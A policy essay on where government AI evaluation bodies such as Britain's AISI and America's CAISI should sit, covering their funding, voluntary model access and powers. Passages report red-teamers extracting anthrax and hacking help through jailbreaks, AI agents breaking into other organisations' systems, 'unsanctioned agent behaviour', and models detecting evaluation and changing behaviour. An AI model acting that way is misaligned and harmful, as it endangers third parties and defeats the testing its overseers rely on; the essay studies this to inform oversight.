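# Where government AI safety and evaluation bodies should sit within public administration

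## What these bodies do and where governments have put them

An AI evaluation body is a government organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards, whether or not it has the power to act on what it finds. It mainly tests frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Britain and the United States announced the first two such bodies in November 2023. By autumn 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) listed five more jurisdictions with something similar: the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada.

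A government can give this work to a small new unit inside a ministry or to an existing regulator, which already enforces law in a field such as medicines, finance or data protection. It can also create a new regulator with its own legal powers, or use a security agency or the centre of government, the offices that directly serve the head of government. A government can also move the body later. Britain moved its own to the centre in July 2026, less than three years after founding it.

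### Five jobs under one name

The term "AI oversight" usually covers five different jobs. Testing means running a model through tasks to find out what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. Pre-deployment testing does this before the developer releases the model, and it depends on unusual access. The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. In a May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST announced agreements for such tests with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

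Writing standards means setting down how developers and testers should work. Standards can stay voluntary, as in the US, or feed into law, as in the EU. Supervision means monitoring a particular firm over time by requesting its records and checking regularly that it does what it promised. Enforcement begins when a firm has broken a legal duty, and it requires a statute, penalties and normally a route of appeal. The remaining job is coordination, which means getting departments to act on the same assessment of the risk. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced an AI Cabinet Committee with himself as chair (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The committee is there to coordinate departments and does not test AI systems or fine firms.

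The jobs can sit in different places because they need different things. Testers need scarce technical skills and access to models, but they can send their written results to anyone. An enforcer can do little without legal powers. Britain separated these jobs in its July 2026 reshuffle, when Burnham dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, AI regulation went to an enlarged business department, online safety to the culture department, and AI strategy and AISI to a new office around the prime minister. A company with a new chatbot may now deal with testers in one part of Whitehall and policy officials in two others.

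Governments can also keep the jobs in one organisation. The US car-safety regulator crashes cars into walls, analyses and publishes the data, and prescribes national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, makes this comparison. But putting testers and decision-makers in the same department does not guarantee that test results will affect decisions. The US Commerce Department, which contains NIST and so CAISI, put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. CAISI had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article of July 2026, judged that the results had little influence on the decision.

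### What makes up a placement

Naming a body's host ministry only partly describes its place in government, because two bodies in the same ministry can differ on most of the six features that matter.

The parent department is the ministry or agency that houses a unit and controls its budget, hiring and reporting line. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced on 24 July that responsibility for the AI Security Institute (AISI) "will move" to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, but AISI's own website still named DSIT as its parent on 22 November, four months after DSIT's dissolution. The dated announcement is the better guide, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), issued in September, is consistent with it. In the US, NIST remains CAISI's formal parent, but the actual reporting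 line is uncertain. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That claim rests on those two people, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it.

The second feature is legal basis. A body has a statutory footing when legislation sets out its existence, duties or powers, so ministers cannot end them simply by deciding to. CAISI got its present role through a direction from the commerce secretary. AISI was transferred in the month Burnham took office, through a machinery-of-government change, the British term for creating, merging or abolishing departments or transferring their functions.

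These bodies' budgets differ in who controls them as well as in size. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think-tank survey from September 2024, noted that the US institute's money came through NIST one year at a time and depended heavily on Congress. CFG expected steadier funding for the EU AI Office because legislation backed it, even though its first €46.5 million came out of existing budgets. AISI reports both an annual sum and "long-term resourcing commitments", which offer some security, though a later government could revise them.

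A body without the power to compel access can test only what companies choose to show it. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Cabinet Office replied, in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the week before. A voluntary arrangement can work well with one company while another withholds a model, and AISI has no regulatory powers to compel access.

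Whether anyone outside government learns of a result depends on the body's freedom to publish. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Burnham about the growing risks, and his office published the letter the next day. The letter found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham had asked for publication and built a speech to Parliament's Liaison Committee around the warning, so the episode is weak evidence about what would happen to a finding he disliked. Transformer reported that in June the administration in Washington stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

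The last question is who appoints and removes the head. A director whom a minister can dismiss at will has reason to consider the minister's reaction when reporting an awkward result, wherever the body formally sits. In April 2026, the White House removed the head of CAISI after four days in the job.

### Where the bodies sit

The UK and US rows below describe November 2026. The other rows come from the two surveys of autumn 2024, by CFG and by Araujo and colleagues, and later decisions may have changed the arrangements they describe. A dash means that those surveys gave no detail on that point, though the government may have acted since.

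| Jurisdiction and body | Parent body | Legal basis | Powers over developers | Budget or staff | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (DSIT until July 2026) | Ministerial decision | None; voluntary access | £66m a year; more than 100 technical staff | November 2026 |
| US: CAISI | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Commerce secretary's direction | None; voluntary agreements | $10m a year | November 2026 |
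| EU: AI Office | European Commission, digital directorate (DG Connect) | EU AI Act | Enforces the Act | €46.5m to set up | September 2024 |
| Japan: AISI Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency (CFG); Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (Araujo and colleagues) | – | None | – | Autumn 2024 |
| South Korea | – | – | – | – | September 2024 |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority | – | None | S$50m to set up, in 2022 | September 2024 |
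| Canada: institute in preparation | – | – | – | C$50m over five years | September 2024 |
| India | – | – | – | – | October 2024 |
| Australia | – | – | – | – | September 2024 |

South Korea and Australia had joined the international network of institutes by September 2024 but had announced little about their plans. Araujo and colleagues listed no institute in India, and the debate there covered health, education and agriculture as much as safety.

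Transformer put the funding of Britain's AISI at almost six times that of its American counterpart, CAISI, while the Associated Press put it at about eight times. At recent exchange rates AISI's £66 million is close to $90 million, so the Associated Press's ratio is more accurate. The gap may widen, because the British Budget of November 2026 allocated another £500 million to a package that includes testing frontier AI. The package also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and Downing Street gave no figure for AISI's share.

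### The first wave, two years on

Araujo and colleagues called the British, American and Japanese institutes a "first wave" because they had so much in common. All were technical bodies inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, but no regulatory powers and no general responsibility for AI in their countries. Their work centred on evaluations, and also included research, standards and cooperation between governments and between government and industry. The EU AI Office did many of the same things but was not in the group, because it also regulates the whole European AI market.

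The study's reason for the narrow mandate was that most effects of AI fall within some sector, whose agencies will handle them better. Frontier models still justify a dedicated body because they change so quickly and governments have so much catching up to do. Critics at the time complained that the institutes were too specialised, neglecting either competitiveness or fairness and bias, that they duplicated existing organisations such as standards bodies, and that their closeness to industry might compromise their impartiality.

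The shared lack of regulatory powers has lasted in London and Washington, but the safety mandate has changed in both. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* linked the new name to chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. It also announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work would not change. This is at least partly believable, since weapons and cyber-attacks had been central to that work from the start.

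The American change went further. The Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in 2025, "pivoting away from 'safety'" in the words of FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. March slides from NIST (2026) list the adoption of AI across the US economy and competition with China among the center's focus areas. An executive order of 29 September 2026 then required federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains, and CAISI was renamed CAISSI. Its remit, published in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, as well as guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by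 foreign governments". The US has thus addressed the old complaint about competitiveness, but it has given its testers a second job that can conflict with the first, because an unflattering report on an American model is useful to a foreign regulator.

The difference in size between the two bodies has also grown. In 2024 the British institute had dozens of researchers and the US institute had around a dozen staff. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, and in July 2026 Transformer put its workforce at more than three times CAISI's.

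### Four positions, and where they part

Supporters of a small specialist unit inside a ministry think governments lack technical knowledge more than they lack laws, and that a new unit can acquire that knowledge fastest. They also argue that companies will show more to a unit that cannot fine them.

People who want to strengthen existing regulators argue that AI causes harm in hospitals, banks and workplaces, where regulators already have legal powers and know the firms. They say that giving those regulators more money and technical staff would bring results without the cost and delay of building a new institution.

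The first argument for a new regulator is that no sector regulator is responsible for frontier models themselves. Only a body with statutory powers can demand access to such a model and stop its release without the developer's agreement.

Those who favour placing these bodies in security agencies or at the centre of government regard the worst risks, such as AI-assisted cyber-attacks and biological weapons, as national security problems that require classified knowledge. The centre can also make other departments act on a warning, which a junior unit in a ministry cannot do.

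Much of this disagreement is about facts, and evidence can narrow it. One question is whether reorganising is worth the money and time it takes. Every option except strengthening existing regulators involves creating or moving a body, and even a small unit loses time when it gets a new parent body. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, that each new department costs at least £15 million upfront and far more in lost productivity. Hiring time matters just as much, because the case for the specialist unit assumes that it recruits faster than a regulator would. If the speed came from a keen prime minister and better pay, a regulator given both might match it.

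People who agree on what to build may still disagree about the order in which to build it. Some would hire the staff first and legislate once government understands what it is regulating, while others expect that the body will never get its powers without a law. Relations with the departments, regulators and agencies already working in the field matter for every option that adds a new body, because it needs their data and cooperation and may compete for their budget. Political support is the hardest of the five to plan for. A body close to the head of government gains when that person cares about AI and is vulnerable when the next one does not. A statute can keep such a body in existence but cannot by itself keep it funded.

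## The case for a small specialist unit inside a ministry

People who favour a specialist unit usually argue that in 2023 very few civil servants could test whether a new language model would help someone make a biological weapon, and that passing a law would not have taught them how. They propose hiring people who can and putting them in an ordinary ministry. The unit would have no duty to license or punish anyone, and somebody else would decide how to respond to a bad test result. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, said in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times feature in The Indian Express, that companies can't be left to "mark their own homework".

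### What has to be true for it to work

The most obvious advantage of a specialist unit is that a minister can set it up quickly, by decision and with money from an existing budget, whereas a regulator with new powers needs an act of Parliament. This speed is useful as long as the early work needs no legal powers, and testing mostly needs only a model, computing time and skilled colleagues. But a later minister can move or close the unit just as easily.

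In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), cites a precedent from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This is a good argument for starting small with people who know the work, but a worse one for starting without powers, since the Factory Act of 1833 also gave the inspectors the right to enter a mill.

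Supporters also expect such a unit to attract people whom government normally can't recruit. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, joined from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Many of his colleagues took a pay cut, according to *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Mint. The usual explanation is that the unit offers interesting work, good colleagues and access to models that are not yet public. AISI's record shows that specialists will join a unit without powers, but not that they would have refused to join one with powers.

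The other reasons for a small specialist unit depend on voluntary access. When a developer lets AISI test an unreleased model, AISI attacks the model's safeguards at no charge and can't fine the developer for what it finds. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Davies told the New York Times. This works only if the developer expects to gain more from the test than it risks, and if nobody with power over the developer objects.

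Supporters also make a more general argument for keeping testing apart from regulation. A company that expects a penalty will bring lawyers as well as engineers to meetings with the testers. If a test result can block a product, the company has a strong reason to dispute the method in court. The testers will then be slow to change a method that has survived a challenge, even though models change every few months. A regulator that has approved a model also has a reason to defend that decision when new tests turn out badly.

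These are good reasons to separate testing from punishment, but they don't justify denying testers a right of access. People often conflate the two. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch doesn't assign blame or liability, but its inspectors have legal powers to enter a site and take evidence. A government could set up an AI unit the same way.

Lastly, the unit is supposed to publish science that regulators and others can use. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 drew on two years of testing, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists the main results. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and in 2025 a model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software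 for running evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it.

Regulators are harder to find among the users. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, said then that it regularly dealt with both companies directly, according to ITPro's *Reports*. It may well read AISI's work too. But publishing results helps only if someone with powers has the staff to understand them and a legal duty to which they are relevant.

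### From taskforce to institute

AISI began as a taskforce on foundation models, which Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. In June, Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its first progress report described it as a "start-up inside government". It was a small technical team, recruited largely from outside the civil service, and the prime minister wanted it to move fast. It became the AI Safety Institute in November, at the Bletchley Park summit.

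The arrangement was therefore never purely a unit inside a ministry. DSIT housed the team, but its chair could go to the prime minister. The link continued under later governments, because Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office, she gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 to become AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. If access to the prime minister made AISI fast, a government that copies the unit without the reporting line may not get the same speed. Research on "pockets of effectiveness" (public organisations that perform well inside states that mostly do not) can help answer whether such political support lasts.

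The February 2025 renaming narrowed the institute's mandate, but its funding kept growing. Mint reports that the government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, while the New York Times put total government backing at £360 million by May 2026. On 24 October, ahead of the Budget, ministers promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The new money equals nearly two years' spending at the current £66 million a year, so the institute's growth depends on how long it has to last.

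AISI did not receive the most money in the Budget. *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, lists £165 million for a new National AI Biosecurity Initiative and £70 million for a centre to track software vulnerabilities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri already count other public bodies among AISI's competitors, and the Budget added at least one more in a field where AISI has tested models from the start.

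### Where AISI sits after the 2026 changes

AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a Cabinet Office fact sheet of 22 July, stated that responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI "will move to the Cabinet Office". An announcement two days later named the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet instead. The two statements are consistent, because the fact sheet describes the new office as housing Number 10 and the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister.

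Later documents follow the same pattern. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office issued a press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), jointly with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department. Cabinet Office spokespeople also answered the press on AISI's behalf in September. Only AISI's own website was out of date. On 30 November, AISI posted its directors' letter to the prime minister on a page that still named DSIT as its parent.

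AISI's minister, however, is partly outside the organisation that houses it, because Narayan holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department. He also attends cabinet. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, described technology policy as scattered across government and found experts divided about the change. According to Raconteur, Hogarth, who still chairs AISI, warned in July that civil servants leave when ministers reorganise them at random.

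AISI, the best example for supporters of the ministry model, spent less than three years in a ministry, and the government that values it most has moved it out. Supporters can reasonably answer that AISI built its team, methods and relations with developers while it was in DSIT, and that its remit did not change with the move. The example supports having a specialist unit without regulatory duties much more strongly than it supports any particular ministry as the host.

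### What its findings have changed

AISI influences developers mostly in private. It tells a developer what it found, and the developer tries to fix the problem and then reports back. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing DSIT's last annual report, write that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. The New York Times watched four of its experts work on a chatbot that had refused to help with anthrax. They used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a method. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

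The Trends Report contains a rough measure of the result. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. Between one generation of models and the next, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, an improvement of about 40 times, though they still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. AISI can probably claim some credit for the improvement, but how much is unknown because developers also have their own safety teams and other outside testers.

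In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to Mythos, a model Anthropic withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. That is extremely quick for a government body, and it is hard to imagine a regulator that must consult and allow appeals moving as fast.

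The clearest effect within government came at the end of November, when Burnham, the prime minister, warned Parliament about AI. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traces the warning to AISI's research on the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own. In 2025 AISI had estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was under five months, and it found that the strongest models since then were improving faster still. Burnham also had the directors' letter, which said, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, that signs of AI systems improving themselves without people might appear only after the process had begun.

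Burnham responded by making control of AI the main aim of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants a "Manchester compact" at the summit that November. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. This is a lot of attention for a unit of AISI's size, but so far these are only intentions. None of the cases above is known to have delayed a developer's launch, and none went through a regulator.

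### Access depends on goodwill, and not only the developers'

Critics have long said that a voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as the companies want it to. Events in autumn 2026 tested that claim, and the trouble came from a source that most people in the debate had ignored.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, told Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model.

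Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, in a report Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official defending it on the grounds that "they're American companies". By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, access returned after 17 days.

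The UK regained access to AI models before their release through lobbying. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report of 12 October, credits talks between the two governments, and Narayan also credited a summit that King Charles had held with technology executives. By then AISI was testing new models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan, when asked whether the arrangement would last, said a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was confident about access to the current generation of models but made no promises about later ones.

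The objection is correct, but it is less clear that a different kind of body would have done better. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, and in August Narayan told Reuters that he would consider regulation to force testing before release if it seemed useful. Such a law would help Britain much more with a reluctant company than with a reluctant American government. In June the US temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively barred foreign users. A company facing both a British testing duty and an American export ban would presumably obey the ban and stay out of the British market.

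AISI can also test open-weight models if developers deny it access to their closed ones, because open-weight models are published and anyone with enough computing power can run them without permission. AISI compared the hacking ability of open and closed models and found that the recent Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a unit shut out of every American laboratory could still learn roughly what their models could do half a year earlier. That delay is tolerable for policy advice, but the results would come too late to help fix a flaw before release.

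Cavanaugh and Camilleri would reduce the dependence by giving AISI more to do. They want it to help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and lead research on how to verify developers' claims. Ministers would have to widen AISI's mandate for some of this. They also warn against overstretching the technical staff, who are the reason people want AISI to do more.

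### It cannot act on what it finds

If AISI's testers concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, they could tell the developer and the prime minister, but they could not stop the release. Narayan told companies in October that they should not release a system they can't adequately control, but this was advice, with no penalty for ignoring it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute that studies data and AI, made a broader version of this criticism in 2024. In *Under the radar?*, its study of how people evaluate foundation models, and its commentary on AISI, it argued that evaluations alone can't establish that AI is safe. A model tested in isolation may behave differently in a product with real users, and developers can limit what an evaluator sees. The institute wanted testing to be part of a regulatory system with legal powers to obtain access and block a release.

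Events since then have supported the point about access. Whether the point about context holds depends on the harm. The safety of an AI tool for reading X-rays depends on the hospital, the patients and the doctor who checks the result, so AISI's tests will reveal very little about it. But a model that explains how to make a weapon is dangerous in any product. AISI has concentrated on weapons and cyber-attacks, and so has kept mostly to harms for which testing the model itself makes sense. Other bodies have to cover the remaining harms, so the criticism applies better to a government that has little besides AISI than to AISI itself.

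Supporters reply that a testing body without powers was always meant to work with other bodies. DSIT said the Trends Report was intended to give decision-makers evidence, not to recommend policy. The Cabinet Office's October plans divide the work in the same way. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, while ministers consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported. If Parliament agrees, the legal duties will fall on essential services such as hospitals and utilities. None of this would let anyone in Britain halt the release of a frontier model, a power that some MPs want to give to a separate regulator.

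*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost 2026) uses a framework from political theory in which accountability has three requirements: others can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. AISI supplies much of the observation when companies cooperate, but it can only ask for a justification, not insist on one, and it cannot impose consequences. Rost also notes that recent models can detect that someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, a problem that no statute would remove. Even a regulator with full legal powers would need testers good enough to notice this, and supporters of the specialist unit would give that as the reason for hiring testers first.

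### Closeness to the firms

AISI's staff include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and it needs all three companies to keep sending it models. A company could respond to a harsh public report by withholding its next model. Even an honest director who wants to protect access will find sensible reasons to settle a problem quietly.

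The industry seems content with the arrangement. techUK asked for more AISI funding in its Budget submission and was pleased when the government provided it. Companies may prefer a competent tester to an incompetent one, or expect AISI's approval to help them sell. Still, regulated industries don't often lobby for a bigger inspectorate, and we would expect this enthusiasm if AISI's work were useful to them and placed little burden on them. OpenAI and Anthropic are also giving the new biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access. That support does not go to AISI, but it makes the same companies benefactors of the government's wider testing effort.

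But AISI has no product to sell and is publicly funded. It says it found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Claude and Gemini. It published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a few weeks later Anthropic left it out of the testing of Mythos 5.1. White House policy is a more likely reason for the exclusion than the published account, but AISI had plainly not kept quiet about problems to keep its access. The directors' November letter also did little to help the industry.

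Mint reports that staff privately discuss their fears about the safety of new systems, and that many want the government to intervene more, but that strict non-disclosure agreements bind them. This suggests a different worry, that the testers' judgement is sound enough but the public hears only part of it. DSIT's list of headline findings from the Trends Report, for instance, covered the whole field and named no company, so a hospital choosing between two models could not have used it to tell which had the weaker safeguards. The secrecy has a purpose, since a detailed account of a jailbreak shows others how to repeat it, and developers would share less if every weakness were published. A government could ease the problem without turning AISI into a regulator by letting it publish a comparison of companies' safeguards once the developers have had time to fix the weaknesses it found.

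## The case for strengthening existing regulators

AISI can warn that a model is dangerous, but somebody else has to act on the warning. Britain already has regulators with legal powers in their own fields, and at least 13 of them have responsibilities that cover AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Supporters of strengthening these regulators would add specific new powers where they find gaps, but see no need for a new institution, except perhaps a small one to advise the existing regulators.

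### Why start with the regulators a country has

The case for strengthening existing regulators rests on the claim that AI causes harm where it is used. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued in 2023 that AI's risk to society arises "at the point where it touches people". She had just testified at a US Senate hearing where others called for a federal AI agency. In The Hill's *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, she asked Congress to make "every agency an AI agency" instead, because the Federal Railroad Administration understands railways and a new AI agency would not. She also warned that a new agency would take years to create. Montgomery denied that corporate self-interest motivated her argument, but IBM develops AI models, and rules on each use of AI leave many of the duties with the businesses that buy those models.

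Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels, two Georgetown University researchers, make the legal case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*. US law requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines and propellers, whether or not the aircraft contains AI, so the FAA can start work without waiting for a divided Congress. Corrigan and Daniels studied the FAA's powers in detail and expect that most other regulators' powers are broad enough too. That is a lot to infer from aviation, where the regulator must certify a new design before an airline can fly it, because few regulators have a power that strong. They accept that agencies would have to rework how they test software and hire more technical staff, and that some uses of AI would fall outside every agency's powers.

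The US Supreme Court complicated this argument in 2024, when it ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Corrigan and Daniels think existing powers may be even more practical as a result, because new rules would attract legal challenges. But the ruling could as easily weaken the case for relying on existing powers. An agency that applies a decades-old law to machine learning depends on its own reading of that law, and judges no longer have to defer to that reading. A new statute that mentioned AI would be easier to defend in court.

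A better argument for strengthening existing regulators is that it is easier to teach experts in many industries how AI works than to teach AI experts about every industry. This seems right for most uses of AI, since someone who has inspected railways for twenty years can learn what to ask about a signalling algorithm faster than a programmer can learn railways. It is much less convincing for frontier testing, which needs specialists of the kind AISI recruits.

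The fullest case against a new agency is *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers that takes no position on policy, published the same article in 2023. The article accepts that AI has a common core of technical knowledge, but argues that deciding how the police may use AI takes different expertise from deciding how a music service may use it, and that dozens of agencies already have that expertise. An agency with authority over every use of AI would, it argues, duplicate all of them and become "a miniature version of all of government". Britain's Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, had similarly concluded in 2020 that a new AI regulator would "inevitably overlap" with the existing ones,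 as quoted in Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*.

The argument that a new agency would duplicate the work of existing regulators is strong against an agency responsible for every use of AI, but it barely applies to a regulator responsible only for frontier models, because no existing agency does that job.

The R Street article also predicts regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Today's leading AI companies would help write the first rules and could use them to raise costs for smaller rivals. The worry is reasonable, and the article notes that senators warmly received OpenAI's Sam Altman when he asked them for regulation. But it claims that the risk is highest for single-industry regulators, and many of the agencies it would rely on are of that kind. The FAA itself was criticized after safety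 failures at companies it oversees, as Corrigan and Daniels acknowledge. Spreading the work across agencies still gives some protection, because an AI company would have to win over a dozen regulators instead of one.

### A chest X-ray and the model behind it

Suppose a company sells British hospitals a program that reads chest X-rays and drafts a report for the doctor. The company built the program on a general-purpose model rented from a large AI developer.

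The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has the strongest powers over this product. The MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* explains that the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 govern medical devices in Great Britain. These regulations cover software that its maker intends for diagnosis. The company must have evidence that the program is safe and does what it claims. For riskier classes of device, an independent approved body checks the evidence before the product goes on sale. Afterwards, the MHRA can demand the technical documents, investigate accidents and take the program off the market.

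Other regulators would examine different aspects of the same product. The Information Commissioner's Office can ask how the company and the hospital protect patients' data. If the program misses disease more often in one ethnic group, the Equality and Human Rights Commission can look at whether the hospital has broken the Equality Act. The Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals in England and can ask whether doctors check the program's reports. Supporters say that a country need not start from nothing, because most of these powers existed before ChatGPT.

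Now suppose the developer updates its model and the program starts to miss small tumours. The MHRA can act against the company, which is legally the manufacturer. It has no similar power over the developer, which never offered its model for a medical purpose. The ICO could question the developer about personal data in the model's training, but the answer would not explain the missed tumours. The company has to find the fault in a model it cannot inspect, and it may have signed a contract that leaves it with the liability. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, found that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often worse placed to spot a risk.

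Medical regulators have had some success with products that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a plan describing future changes to an AI device and how the manufacturer will test them. If the agency approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The agency adapted a procedure it already had, and Congress gave it a secure legal basis in 2022. The plan only works for changes that the manufacturer controls or at least knows about, so it would not help a company whose supplier had altered the underlying model without telling it.

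Healthcare is also an easy case. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that healthcare is well regulated and social security much less so (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026, transcript of evidence). Her example was the tax authority's use of AI to find people who had kept claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the claimants had not left for good. Some had flown out of the UK and returned across the Irish land border, where the data did not record them. Nobody checks a benefits algorithm before use the way an approved body checks a medical device, and more funding for the MHRA would not change that.

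### Britain's decision of 2023

The British government adopted the regulator-led approach in a March 2023 white paper, which set out five principles for each regulator to apply within its own field: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. There was no new law, so regulators had no legal duty to follow the principles. According to the MHRA, ministers also expected regulators to publish guidance, to work together where one business answered to several of them, and to monitor their own effectiveness. Regulators would therefore assess themselves, which Sunak objected to AI companies doing.

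In February 2024 the government announced a modest £10 million to build regulators' AI skills. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes recalls in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* that it asked thirteen regulators that year to set out their strategic approaches to AI. An even split would have given each less than £800,000, enough for a few specialists for a year or two. AISI now spends more than £60 million a year. Holmes, who wants a new AI law, thinks that having many regulators without AI expertise amounts in practice to having "no competent regulator at all".

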